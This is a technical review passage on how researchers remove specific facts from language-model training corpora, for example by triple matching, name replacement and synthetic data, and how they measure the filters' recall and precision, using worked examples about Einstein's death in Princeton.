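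### Subjects left out of the corpus

Researchers who create their own corpus can decide which subjects it covers. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 chosen documents, nearly all Wikipedia articles. To check whether models trained on SYNTH know its subjects, the researchers asked them to describe subjects from other articles.

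They selected 600 such articles and matched them to the 500 original subjects in popularity and in the share that were about people. The table shows how often each model declined to answer and what share of the checkable statements in its other answers was correct. The comparison model, OLMoE, was trained on ordinary web text.

| Model and subjects | Declined | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model, subjects in the corpus | 20% | 82% |
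| SYNTH model, subjects left out | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, subjects in the SYNTH corpus | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE, subjects left out of SYNTH | 7% | 81% |

OLMoE was almost equally accurate on both groups, so the left-out subjects were probably not much harder. The SYNTH model's lower accuracy is good evidence that its knowledge depends on which articles the corpus covers.

Many of the left-out subjects' names still appeared in the corpus. An exact search of the training text found 298 of the 600 article titles, and 360 when it included alternative titles. Articles on other subjects mention these names in passing, even in a corpus built from a fixed list of sources.

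The researchers point out that the counts overstate the leak. The title "The 1" accounts for 87,597 of the 279,016 matches, and most of these surely have nothing to do with the article. A passing mention may also contain nothing useful about the subject. But even for the 302 subjects whose titles never appeared, 55% of the model's checkable statements were correct when it answered. Some of these may have been safe generalities. Others may have come from passages that use another name for the subject, or from the language models that wrote the corpus, which had probably been trained on other text about the same subjects. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

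Leaving out subjects in this way supports the claim that the model is more reliable on the subjects in its corpus than on others. The method is less suited to individual facts, because it compares different subjects rather than the same fact with and without exposure. It also requires a specially written corpus, because ordinary web text already mentions every well-known person, and leaving one out would mean finding and deleting those mentions.

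### Invented people and facts

If researchers invent a person, no existing text contains facts about that person, such as where they died. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li popularized the use of invented people by training models on synthetic biographies. According to *It's All Training*, they used such data to estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The estimate requires knowing how much information the training data contains, which nobody knows for web text.

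In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used invented families to study whether models understand relations such as father and son. Each name has three parts, drawn from three lists of 100 made-up tokens, giving a million possible names. A program draws names and jobs at random, links the people as relatives or friends, and turns each triple into a sentence using one of four templates. The researchers then trained small models from scratch on these sentences.

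For some families, the researchers stated a relation in only one direction. The text might contain "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A", although it gave both directions for other families. A model that supplies the missing statement must have inferred it. With the best settings, the models got more than 95% of these questions right. The researchers didn't need a filter to separate the conclusion from the premise, because they never wrote the conclusion.

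Random assignment also removes most shallow cues, because a model can't guess a person's job or relatives from a made-up name. It handles these cues much more convincingly than the close wrong answers in the Persian study do.

Invented data therefore gives the strongest evidence about what a model can learn under known conditions, but the results can depend heavily on those conditions. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave models a family relation between new people and asked them to complete the inverse. The models were right 13.5% of the time when the training text described each family in one version of a paragraph, and 95% of the time when it used ten versions.

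Natural text has no such setting. It may contain ten thousand different descriptions of one person and a single sentence about another, and it connects both to places, events and other people. An experiment with invented families can show that inference is possible, but not whether a model trained on web text inferred a particular fact about Einstein.

### Replacing every name

Researchers can also keep natural text and remove the names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) does this to train models that rely on the documents they are given instead of on memory. A program finds the names of people, places, organisations and other entities, and replaces each with a placeholder such as "PERSON184". The same name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, so the text still makes sense. Placeholders are specific to each document, which stops the model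 from combining what different documents say about the same person, such as Einstein.

The program keeps dates and numbers, as well as descriptions that can identify a person, such as "the 44th President". It doesn't link different names for the same person, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders. Cohen and colleagues estimate from a check of 50 documents that the program catches about 87% of names.

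They trained pairs of models on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens, one on the original text and one on the altered text. After fine-tuning on LAMA's training questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters pretrained on 20 billion tokens scored 33.8% on LAMA without any supporting text if its pretraining data contained names, and 3.7% if it didn't.

The drop is large, but the test partly guarantees it because Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in the questions. Even a model that has memorised every fact about Einstein can't correctly answer where PERSON184 died. One of their tables includes a version of the model tested with real names, which scores 2.9% on questions without supporting text, the same as with placeholders. But their description of this experiment covers only questions with supporting text, so they may not have run the other test separately. If they did, the matching scores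 show that replacing the names in the questions doesn't explain the drop.

They also varied the share of recognised names they replaced in the training text. The scores below are averages for LAMA and SQuAD without supporting text, for a model trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Share of recognised names replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

With half the names replaced, the model kept about 60% of its accuracy. If the program chose those names at random, only about a quarter of the sentences with two names would have kept both. The model seems to have learned many facts from the statements that remained, so a filter that catches most statements of a fact, but not all, may still let the model learn it. This evidence is indirect, because replacing names in the questions makes these scores harder to interpret too.

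Replacing names in the training data supports claims about how a model uses text it can see. Cohen and colleagues gave their models trained on 10 billion tokens Wikipedia passages and asked questions about them. The model trained without names scored 44.9, and the ordinary one scored 35.7. A model evidently doesn't need to know many facts about the people in a passage to read it.

The method can't test whether a particular fact carries over from English to Persian, because that test needs the fact to be in the English text and the name to link the two languages. It also changes almost every document, so it can't separate the effect of a few hundred test facts from the effect of training on text without names.

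### Well-known facts in ordinary text

That leaves studies of real, well-known facts in text that people wrote for other purposes. To test whether a model that learned Einstein's place of death in English can recall it in Persian, researchers need two versions of a Persian corpus, one with the fact and one without. The versions should otherwise be as similar as possible, including in what they say about other people who died in Princeton.

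Triple matching tries to produce the second version by searching for the subject, the object and sometimes the relation, so it doesn't need the wording of the test question. The paragraph about Einstein's last days shares only two consecutive words with that question, but a search for paragraphs containing both "Einstein" and "Princeton" would find it. The same search would also find a paragraph about his work in Princeton that never mentions his death.

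## Matching subject, relation and object: the procedure

Triple matching was first used to collect sentences about known facts. Retraining studies use the same search to delete such sentences, so a different kind of error matters most.

### From collecting sentences to deleting them

To train a program that extracts facts from text, researchers used to need sentences labelled by hand with the relations they express. These were scarce. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, cite a labelled collection of about 17,000 examples. Instead of human labels, they used 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a public database similar to Wikidata. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that name both entities of a fact and used each one as an example of the fact's relation. They called this distant supervision because the labels come from a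 database rather than from someone who has read the sentence.

The method assumes only that a sentence naming both entities "might express" the relation. Mintz and colleagues use the relation between a place and the region that contains it as an example. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" expresses this relation, but a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France does not. Their program could tolerate bad matches because it pooled evidence from all the sentences about a pair of entities. It extracted 10,000 new facts, about two thirds of which were correct.

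Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to Wikidata in *T-REx*, the source of LAMA's T-REx sentences. It contains 11 million links between triples and the opening sections of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles, or almost two per sentence. Nadkarni and colleagues cite this work to support using co-occurrence as a proxy for a statement of the fact, but they warn that a document can name Paris and France without mentioning that Paris is the capital.

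Distant supervision uses this proxy to collect examples, so it needs most sentences that name both entities to state the fact. Mintz and colleagues could afford to miss sentences that state the fact without naming both entities, because each was only one example out of many. Deletion has to remove every sentence that states the fact, including those, so the success of distant supervision is weak evidence that the same search is good enough for deletion.

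### The algorithm

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the test facts and write them as triples.
2. List the surface forms of every subject and object in the language of the corpus.
3. Normalise the text, so that different encodings of the same word become identical, and split it into text units.
4. Search each unit for all the surface forms, and record which entity each hit names and where it begins and ends.
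5. Apply the match rule, and flag the unit if it matches at least one test fact.
6. Delete the flagged units or put other text in their place.
7. Log each flagged unit with the fact and the strings that triggered the match.

In pseudocode, steps 3 to 7 look like this:

```
names = surface forms of all subjects and objects
for unit in split(normalise(corpus)):
    hits = find_all(names, unit)
    matched = [fact for fact in test_facts if match(fact, hits, unit)]
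    if matched is empty:
        write unit to new_corpus
    else:
        write (unit, matched, hits) to log
        write replacement(unit) to new_corpus    # empty if deleting
```

Researchers need the log to see which facts caused most of the deletion and to check a sample of the flagged units by hand, though the filtered corpus is complete without it.

### Finding the names

Sindlinger and colleagues draw the names for each entity from Wikidata's labels, aliases and demonyms (words such as "Italian"), from the aliases that come with BEAR, and from a hand-made table of countries and capitals. They match whole words only, so "Oman" does not match inside "woman". They ignore case except in short acronyms, where ignoring it would make every "us" count as a mention of the United States.

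Whole-word matching is harder in languages that attach endings to names. The Finnish for "in Princeton" is "Princetonissa", which a search for the whole word "Princeton" misses. Researchers can list the inflected forms or allow small differences in spelling. *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* (2022) links triples to Wikipedia sentences by reducing words to their stems and accepting strings whose Levenshtein distance from a listed alias is less than 2. This distance is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one string into the other.

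A tolerance of one edit matches "Enstein" to "Einstein" but misses "Einstien", which is two substitutions away. It also treats "Iran" and "Iraq" as the same name, and "Weinstein" as a spelling of "Einstein" if the search ignores capitals. For removing test facts, a longer list of exact forms seems safer.

The Aho–Corasick algorithm, a standard method from 1975, finds all the names in one pass through the corpus, however long the list of names is. It combines the names into a single structure in which names that begin with the same characters share a path, then follows the text through this structure one character at a time. Searching for each name separately would take thousands of passes.

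The alternative is an index, which records where strings occur so researchers can look them up without reading the corpus. Infini-gram mini works this way. Building an index takes time and disk space, but it is worthwhile if researchers want to look up many candidate facts before choosing which to test. To find documents that contain both names in a pair, they look up each name and keep the documents that appear in both results.

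Nadkarni and colleagues used the search command of WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), a toolkit for examining large corpora. The command searches for exact strings, and it returned the documents that mention each entity and the character positions where each mention starts and ends.

### Three match rules

Nadkarni and colleagues define the filter formally. Let $E$ be the set of test facts, and let $g(d,e)$ be 1 if document $d$ matches fact $e$ and 0 otherwise. The filter flags $d$ if it matches any of the facts:

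$$f(d,E)=\bigvee_{e\in E} g(d,e)$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", so $f(d,E)$ is 1 if any $g(d,e)$ is 1. The formula works equally well if $d$ is a sentence or a paragraph. Match rules differ in how they define $g$.

Let $A(s)$ be the list of surface forms of the subject $s$, and $A(o)$ the list for the object $o$. For a fact $e=(s,r,o)$, the three rules set $g(d,e)=1$ under these conditions:

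- Co-occurrence match: $d$ contains a string from $A(s)$ and a string from $A(o)$.
- Subject match: $d$ contains a string from $A(s)$.
- Relation match: $d$ satisfies the co-occurrence match and also passes a test for the relation $r$.

Oji and colleagues implement the co-occurrence match by listing every pair of subject and object surface forms. For the triple (Albert Einstein, field of work, physics), they have 2 forms of "Einstein" and 5 Persian forms of "physics", so there are 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. They delete a sentence if it contains both members of at least one pair. The program can check all 10 pairs by searching for just the 7 individual strings.

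The next table applies the rules to four invented sentences, taken one at a time, for the fact that Einstein died in Princeton.

| Sentence | Relation match | Co-occurrence match | Subject match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein died in Princeton. | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Einstein gave a lecture in Princeton. | kept | flagged | flagged |
| Einstein played the violin. | kept | kept | flagged |
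| He died at Princeton Hospital. | kept | kept | kept |

For a given text unit, subject match flags everything that co-occurrence match flags, and co-occurrence match flags everything that relation match flags. A stricter filter therefore never misses more than a looser one, but it also deletes more harmless text. None of the three rules flags the last sentence, because it contains a pronoun instead of Einstein's name.

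Some studies use variants of these rules. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried flagging every document that names either the subject or the object. Sindlinger and colleagues delete every sentence that names both entities, as well as sentences that name only one if fewer than 30,000 sentences in the corpus mention that entity. For a fact about an obscure painter born in France, this removes every sentence that names the painter but leaves sentences that name only France. The limit keeps the filter from deleting too much of the corpus, but it also makes the filter more thorough for some facts than for others.

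The next table shows how much text the rules remove. The figures for Nadkarni and colleagues are shares of the stretch of training data they altered in one of their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Text unit | Rule | Facts | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oji and colleagues | sentence | co-occurrence | 500 | 0.61% of tokens |
| Oji and colleagues | sentence | subject | 500 | 8.50% of tokens |
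| Sindlinger and colleagues, Wikipedia | sentence | co-occurrence, plus single names below the limit | 659 | 1.20% of sentences |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | document | co-occurrence | 272 | 4.7% of tokens |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | document | either entity | 272 | 53.4% of tokens |

The studies differ in language, corpus and choice of facts, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Within each study, dropping the requirement that both names appear increases the amount of deleted text more than tenfold.

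### Sentences, paragraphs and documents

The choice of text unit matters as much as the match rule. In the earlier paragraph about Einstein's last days, the first sentence names Einstein, and the second says that "he" died at Princeton Hospital. If the unit is the sentence, co-occurrence match keeps both sentences, because neither names both Einstein and the hospital. Subject match deletes the first sentence but keeps the second, which gives the place of death. If the unit is the paragraph or the document, either rule deletes the whole passage.

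Deleting a single sentence can also change the meaning of the text that remains. If the sentence before the deleted one is about Niels Bohr and the one after it is "He died in Princeton", "he" now seems to refer to Bohr, who died in Copenhagen. A program that deletes millions of sentences will probably create some false statements like this, but they are unlikely to be about the test facts.

Sentence boundaries are not always reliable either. A simple program may split "A. Einstein" after the initial or "Princeton, N.J." after the first full stop. Oji and colleagues split the Persian text with ParsiNorm, a toolkit for the language, and cut sentences of more than 300 characters into shorter chunks at word boundaries. If a long sentence mentions Einstein at the start and Princeton at the end, the names can end up in different chunks, and co-occurrence match misses the sentence.

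Documents avoid these problems but include a lot of unrelated text. A long web page may mention Einstein in one paragraph and Princeton's football team in another. Long documents are more likely to contain any given pair of names, which helps explain why Nadkarni and colleagues' co-occurrence match replaced 2.2% of the documents but 4.7% of the tokens. In an extreme case they cite, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) removed 30% of the pretraining corpus by removing every document in which terms from a set of factual questions occurred together.

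A paragraph is usually long enough to include the name a pronoun refers to, and short enough that its sentences share a topic. Co-occurrence match on paragraphs should therefore catch many statements that it misses on sentences, while deleting much less text than it does on documents. It would still miss the paragraph about Einstein's death in a biography that names him only in the title and first paragraph and later calls him "he" or "the physicist".

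Paragraph breaks in web text are unreliable, because the programs that extract text from web pages may drop them or add one after every line. The filter could instead use a sliding window, examining every run of three consecutive sentences and deleting all three if they contain both names. The window size is hard to choose without data, because the distance between the two names varies from text to text.

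### Testing for the relation

None of these retraining studies requires a passage to state the relation before deleting it. This is usually sensible when a study needs the fact to be absent. A relation match tests only the units that co-occurrence match has flagged, so it can keep harmless text but can't find more statements of the fact. When the units are sentences, it can keep very little, because co-occurrence match removes only 0.61% of the Persian tokens. But each sentence that the relation test wrongly clears leaves a statement of the fact in the corpus.

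Other experiments do need a relation match. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model learns where Einstein died from statements of the fact, or just from his name appearing near "Princeton". They have to delete the statements but keep the other passages where both names appear, which they can't do by matching names alone.

The fastest test for the relation is to search for keywords, such as "died", "death" and "passed away". The program can do this in the same pass as the names, which adds almost no computing time, but someone has to write a list of keywords for every relation and language. *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* matches the relation in roughly this way, using aliases from the knowledge base, but to link facts to sentences rather than to delete text. A keyword may also belong to a different fact, as in "After his sister died, Einstein stayed in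 Princeton."

Templates are stricter and take only slightly more compute. A pattern such as "{subject} died in {object}" rarely flags a harmless sentence, but it misses "Einstein died in a hospital in Princeton" unless it allows for extra words. Sindlinger and colleagues use patterns for phrases such as "died in" and "capital of", but only to classify the training sentences that their attribution methods identified as influential.

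Keywords and templates both fail when a text only implies the relation. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) compares models fine-tuned on direct statements of a fact with models fine-tuned on passages that imply it. In one implicit passage, London and Rome occur with France as often as Paris does, so counting names doesn't reveal the capital. The models learned the factual association more easily from the implicit text. A template filter could therefore delete the direct statements and keep the passages that models learn from more easily.

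An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, can handle more varied wording. Here it would estimate whether the flagged sentence implies "Albert Einstein died in Princeton". A relation extractor such as REBEL, which Joo and colleagues used to confirm that their test facts were present, could do a similar job. Both kinds of program are often small, but they need enough training data in the language of the corpus, which may be a problem for Persian.

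The most flexible option is to ask a large language model. Nadkarni and colleagues gave GPT-5 a question, its correct answer and a document, and asked whether the document contained enough information to answer the question correctly. In two looser versions of the prompt, they asked whether the document allowed an educated guess and whether it was on the same topic. Researchers who also want to remove hints could use the educated-guess version as their match rule. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check their filter, on up to 20 documents per fact, because judging the millions of documents in a batch would have been impractical.

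Judging only the flagged text takes much less compute. As a rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on one. Training a Persian model with 572 million parameters on the full corpus of 68.8 billion tokens, including the repeated English text, therefore takes about $2.4\times10^{20}$ operations. The table estimates how many operations a judge with 8 billion parameters would add, excluding the instructions that accompany each passage.

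| Text given to the judge | Tokens | Operations | Relative to one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged by co-occurrence match | 0.37 billion | $6\times10^{18}$ | 2.5% |
| Sentences flagged by subject match | 5.1 billion | $8\times10^{19}$ | 35% |
| The whole Persian corpus, read once | 60.5 billion | $9.7\times10^{20}$ | 410% |

The instructions could easily triple the first figure, but it would still be small. An entailment model with 400 million parameters would need about a twentieth of the computation. Judging a list of flagged sentences therefore takes little computation, although judging a whole corpus would take enough to be a good reason not to do it.

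The second row may be the most useful. If the judge reads the paragraph around each mention of Einstein, it can tell that the "he" who died in Princeton is Einstein, and that the paragraph about the violin doesn't state where he died. This would require more processing than the table suggests, because paragraphs are longer than sentences, but it could catch statements that sentence-level subject matching misses.

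### Deleting, replacing and swapping

Deletion makes the corpus smaller, which could lower a model's accuracy even if the deleted text had nothing to do with the test facts. To check for this, Oji and colleagues make a control corpus by deleting 7.79% of the tokens at random, while keeping every sentence that names a test subject or object. This leaves about as much text as subject match does, but keeps all the factual evidence.

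They also tried replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones. Subject match removes the Persian spelling of a name from the corpus, so a model might fail because it doesn't recognise the name rather than because it never learned the fact. To separate these two problems, they wrote 100 neutral Persian sentences for each type of entity, such as person or city, and replaced each deleted sentence with one of them. Each neutral sentence had to be true of every test subject of its type and contain no words that hint at the relation. For famous people, one could be "{subject} is well known". The replacements restored only about 0.25 of the 5.1 billion deleted tokens, so they preserve the names but not the size of the corpus.

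Nadkarni and colleagues keep the size of the training data constant by replacing each flagged document with an unrelated one from later in the data. Over 96% of the replacements have exactly the same number of tokens as the original. When a replacement is slightly too long, they shift the tokens after it to the right and cut off the end of the sequence. All the other documents stay in their original order, so little changes besides the swapped text.

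Swapping documents changes the content of the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the change in token frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. For the 272 facts in the table above, the divergence was 0.010 when they replaced documents naming both entities and 0.096 when they replaced those naming either one. The broader rule therefore changes the training data much more, even though the number of tokens stays almost the same.

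### Choosing facts that can be removed

Some facts are unsuitable for this procedure. Oji and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 propose 70 triples for each of 20 relations. A native speaker of Persian then checked them and discarded or replaced many, leaving 25 per relation.

The subject and object need clearly different names. In Persian, the word for the German language is the word for Germany plus one letter, so a search for the country's name can also match inside the name of the language. Oji and colleagues therefore replaced (Germany, official language, German) with (Austria, official language, German). Sindlinger and colleagues dropped pairs that share a surface form, such as Italy and Italian, and pairs in which one name contains the other, such as Mexico City and Mexico. Nadkarni and colleagues kept such pairs but required the two names to appear in different places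 in the text. "Microsoft Windows" alone then doesn't count as a mention of both the product and the company, but "Microsoft Windows is a product of Microsoft" does.

The list of objects must include every correct answer. Stephen Hawking worked in cosmology and physics. If the list contains only cosmology, the sentences that link him to physics stay in the corpus as leaks. Similarly, a filter that looks only for "Princeton" keeps "Einstein died in New Jersey", which is enough to rule out Berlin as his place of death.

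A text often gives a person's full name once and then only the surname, so Oji and colleagues list "Picasso" as well as "Pablo Picasso". They checked these variants against the English and Persian Wikipedias. The short form also matches other people with the same surname, so facts about people with very common surnames make poor test facts.

The facts should also involve many different subjects. A model asked to propose facts tends to repeat the same famous names, and if Einstein appeared in five triples, co-occurrence match would delete sentences linking him to five different objects. Oji and colleagues had 437 subjects in their 500 triples.

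Removing text that matches very frequent subjects distorts the corpus. Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone accounted for about 6% of the Persian tokens under subject match, so Oji and colleagues excluded these five subjects. The 437 subjects they kept together account for only 8.5%.

If a fact is too rare in the corpus, there is no text to delete. Sindlinger and colleagues found that for 5,938 of BEAR's 7,731 facts, no sentence in their 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, names both entities. They kept only the facts with at least 10 sentences naming both, which left 601. On Wikipedia, 3,221 facts met the same requirement. They then deleted text only for the facts that a model trained on the full corpus had learned, since deleting text for the others would shrink the corpus without testing anything.

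Together, these criteria favour entities of middling fame. The typical subject in the Persian study occurs some 35,000 to 40,000 times in its corpus. A model can learn something about a subject that appears this often, and researchers can still remove it without much damage to the rest of the text. Results for such subjects may not hold for Iran or China, which appear so often in Persian text that researchers had to leave them out of the study.

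## Recall and precision of the match

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can keep a text unit that states a test fact, which is a miss, or delete one that doesn't, which is a false alarm. Let $S$ be the set of text units that state a test fact and $F$ the set of units that the filter flags. Then

$$\text{filter recall}=\frac{|F\cap S|}{|S|}\qquad\qquad \text{filter precision}=\frac{|F\cap S|}{|F|}$$

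where $F\cap S$ is the set of flagged units that do state a test fact, and the bars count the units in a set. Each miss lowers recall and each false alarm lowers precision. Researchers need both figures, because a filter that deletes the entire corpus has a recall of 100%.

### Eight passages about Einstein

These eight invented passages test the match rules on the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton.

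| No. | Passage | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Albert Einstein died in Princeton in 1955. | yes |
| 2 | Einstein refused surgery. He died in Princeton the next day. | yes |
| 3 | The father of relativity died in Princeton. | yes |
| 4 | Einstein worked in Princeton for more than twenty years. | no |
| 5 | Anna Einstein, a baker, died in Princeton in 1987. | no |
| 6 | Einstein; Ulm, 1879; Princeton, 1955 | yes |
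| 7 | Einstein played the violin. | no |
| 8 | Bread needs flour, water and salt. | no |

Passage 6 is a row from a table of physicists. The column headings ("Name", "Born" and "Died") are in a separate text unit. The filter lists "Albert Einstein" and "Einstein" for the subject and "Princeton" for the object. It matches the relation by keyword search, which requires both names and the word "died" or "death".

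There are eight text units if each is a paragraph and nine if each is a sentence, because passage 2 has two sentences. Only the second of these states the fact, so four units state it either way.

| Text unit | Rule | Passages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | relation match | 1, 5 | 1/4 = 25% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Sentence | co-occurrence match | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
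| Sentence | subject match | 1, 2 (first sentence), 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Paragraph | relation match | 1, 2, 5 | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Paragraph | co-occurrence match | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Paragraph | subject match | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |

Every rule misses passage 3, because "the father of relativity" isn't on the list of names. Relation match also misses the table row, which has no word for dying, and it wrongly flags the baker.

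Subject match deletes more than co-occurrence match here but finds no more statements. Its recall is higher only when a text names Einstein but gives the place in a form that isn't on the list, as in "Einstein died in the college town where he had worked". When subject match is applied to sentences, recall slightly understates its effect, because the sentence left in passage 2 no longer shows who died in Princeton.

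Paragraphs do better than sentences on both measures, but the example makes them look better than they are because its paragraphs are so short. If a real paragraph has ten sentences and one of them gives Einstein's place of death, deleting the paragraph counts as a correct decision, although nine tenths of the deleted text may be harmless. Researchers who care about the damage to the corpus should also count tokens.

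The percentages mean little because they depend on the mix of passages. Einstein lived in Princeton for over two decades, so a real corpus probably has many sentences like passage 4 for each one like passage 1. Precision for this fact would then be lower than in the table.

### How many statements get through

If a fact appears $n$ times in a corpus and the filter's recall for that fact is $R$, then $n(1-R)$ statements of it remain. A recall that is high enough for a rare fact can therefore be far too low for a common one.

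| Statements in the corpus | Left at 50% recall | Left at 95% recall | Left at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The lower rows are realistic for well-known facts. In the Persian study, the co-occurrence match removed 0.37 billion tokens for 500 facts, or about 740,000 tokens per fact. At 40 tokens per sentence, that is more than 18,000 sentences per fact. However, a few very common facts probably account for much of the total, and many of the sentences won't state the fact.

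Whether 100 leftover statements matter depends on how many a model needs to learn a fact, and no experiment has found a fixed number. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained small and medium-sized models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tracked how often each model had seen each fact. It measured accuracy as a function of the number of encounters, because there may be no clear point at which a model learns a fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the corpus. This holds across languages, appears early in pretraining and becomes more pronounced later. The evidence is a correlation, so some of the effect may come from other text about well-known subjects, which also helps a model guess.

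Sindlinger and colleagues set their minimum at 10 sentences naming both entities because they judged, without measuring it, that a model would have too little evidence below that. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that models can store two bits of knowledge per parameter, based on models trained on each invented fact 1,000 times. That many exposures brought the models close to their full capacity, but a model may need far fewer to learn a single fact.

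If ten statements are roughly the minimum, a filter needs a recall above 99.5% to bring a fact with 2,000 statements below that number. Few filters are likely to be that good. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a series of classifiers that select factual documents for training. The classifiers were trained on several hundred thousand documents labelled by a large language model, and the early stages were designed for high recall. The series keeps about 95% of the relevant documents. In a filter that deletes facts, the same recall would leave about 100 of the 2,000 statements.

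The formula also requires the recall for each fact separately. Suppose a corpus contains 1,900 statements of one fact and 100 of another, and the filter catches every statement of the first but none of the second because a name is missing from its list. Recall over both facts is 95%, but every statement of the second fact remains in the corpus. Misses like this are likely to cluster, because one missing alias affects every sentence that uses it, and web pages often contain copied wording. Average recall over a whole test set can therefore be high even when the filter misses nearly every statement of some facts.

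### Measured precision on sentences

The best figures for co-occurrence match on sentences come from early work on distant supervision, where false matches were the main concern. *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) took pairs of entities linked by a relation in Freebase and looked at sentences that name both. It checked 100 sentences for each of three relations in each of two collections. The table shows how many did not state the relation.

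| Relation | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| Contains (a place within another) | 20% | 10% |

Precision was therefore 62% to 80% in the newspaper and 80% to 90% in Wikipedia. Each figure is based on 100 sentences, so the true values could easily be eight or nine points higher or lower. The paper gives the average error for Wikipedia as about 13%, but the three Wikipedia error rates average nearly 17%.

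Riedel and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to their purposes. A newspaper reporting on events in a country names the citizens involved, usually without needing to mention their nationality. A Wikipedia article about a person states such facts deliberately, then seldom names the person and the country together again. A general web corpus contains both kinds of text, so precision is probably lower there than on Wikipedia.

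*T-REx* shows that precision also varies greatly between relations. In its evaluation, crowdworkers read 700 Wikipedia openings and judged 2,600 links between triples and text, counting a link as correct only if the document stated the triple explicitly. The entity-pair rule links a triple to every sentence that mentions both its entities, by name or pronoun. The stricter rule also requires the sentence to name the relation.

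| Relation | Entity pair | Entity pair and relation |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 88% | 95.7% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 100% |
| Country of citizenship | 91% | 100% |
| Spouse | 75% | 94% |
| Capital | 40% | 100% |
| Shares border with | 14% | 100% |

A person's name and exact date of birth rarely appear together unless the text is stating when the person was born. But a country and its capital often appear together in sentences that don't say the city is the capital, such as "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland". In one of the paper's examples of a wrong link, the entity-pair rule counts a sentence saying that David Bowie was born in London to his mother, Margaret Mary, as a statement that she died in London.

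Requiring a match on the relation improves accuracy but loses most of the statements. The entity-pair rule produced 11.1 million links and the stricter rule 1.2 million. Multiplying these counts by the overall accuracies gives about 9.8 million and 1.15 million correct links, so the stricter rule found only about 12% as many. Some of this loss occurs because only the entity-pair rule resolves pronouns. Even so, a filter that removed only passages with a listed name for the relation would leave a large share of the statements in the corpus.

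A third rule in *T-REx* may be more useful for deletion. It treats every sentence in an article's opening as being about the article's subject, so it links "He died in Princeton" to Einstein even though the sentence doesn't name him. It produced 5.2 million links and was 97.8% accurate. A filter could do the same by flagging every sentence that mentions Princeton in any document whose title names Einstein. This should work well on encyclopedias and obituaries, but much less well on forums or news pages, whose titles often don't name the people they discuss.

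### Measured precision on documents

Whole documents are a harder case for co-occurrence match. For ParaRel and three sets of multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge up to three ways of finding relevant documents: co-occurrence match, BM25 and DPR. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. DPR compares embeddings of the question and the document.

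GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and the method, and that 39.8% to 91.8% were at least on the same topic. Nadkarni and colleagues tested co-occurrence match only on ParaRel, and they plot the result without giving its value. It must lie between 9.8% and 61.3%, so at least 38.7% of the documents their filter replaced for ParaRel facts probably didn't state the fact. They describe co-occurrence match as comparable to BM25 on ParaRel, and DPR as worse than BM25 on every dataset.

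The comparison with BM25 puts co-occurrence match at a disadvantage. For each item, GPT-5 judged the 20 documents BM25 ranked highest, but a random 20 of those flagged by co-occurrence match, which doesn't rank documents. The two methods still scored similarly, which suggests that co-occurrence match is more precise across all the documents each method flags.

The judge is also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled a random 20 pairs of items and documents for each combination of dataset and method, and compared the answers with GPT-5's using Cohen's kappa:

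$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the human and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and the result was 0.54. If both had answered "yes" half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean that they agreed on 77% of the pairs and disagreed on nearly one in four. The percentages are therefore rough.

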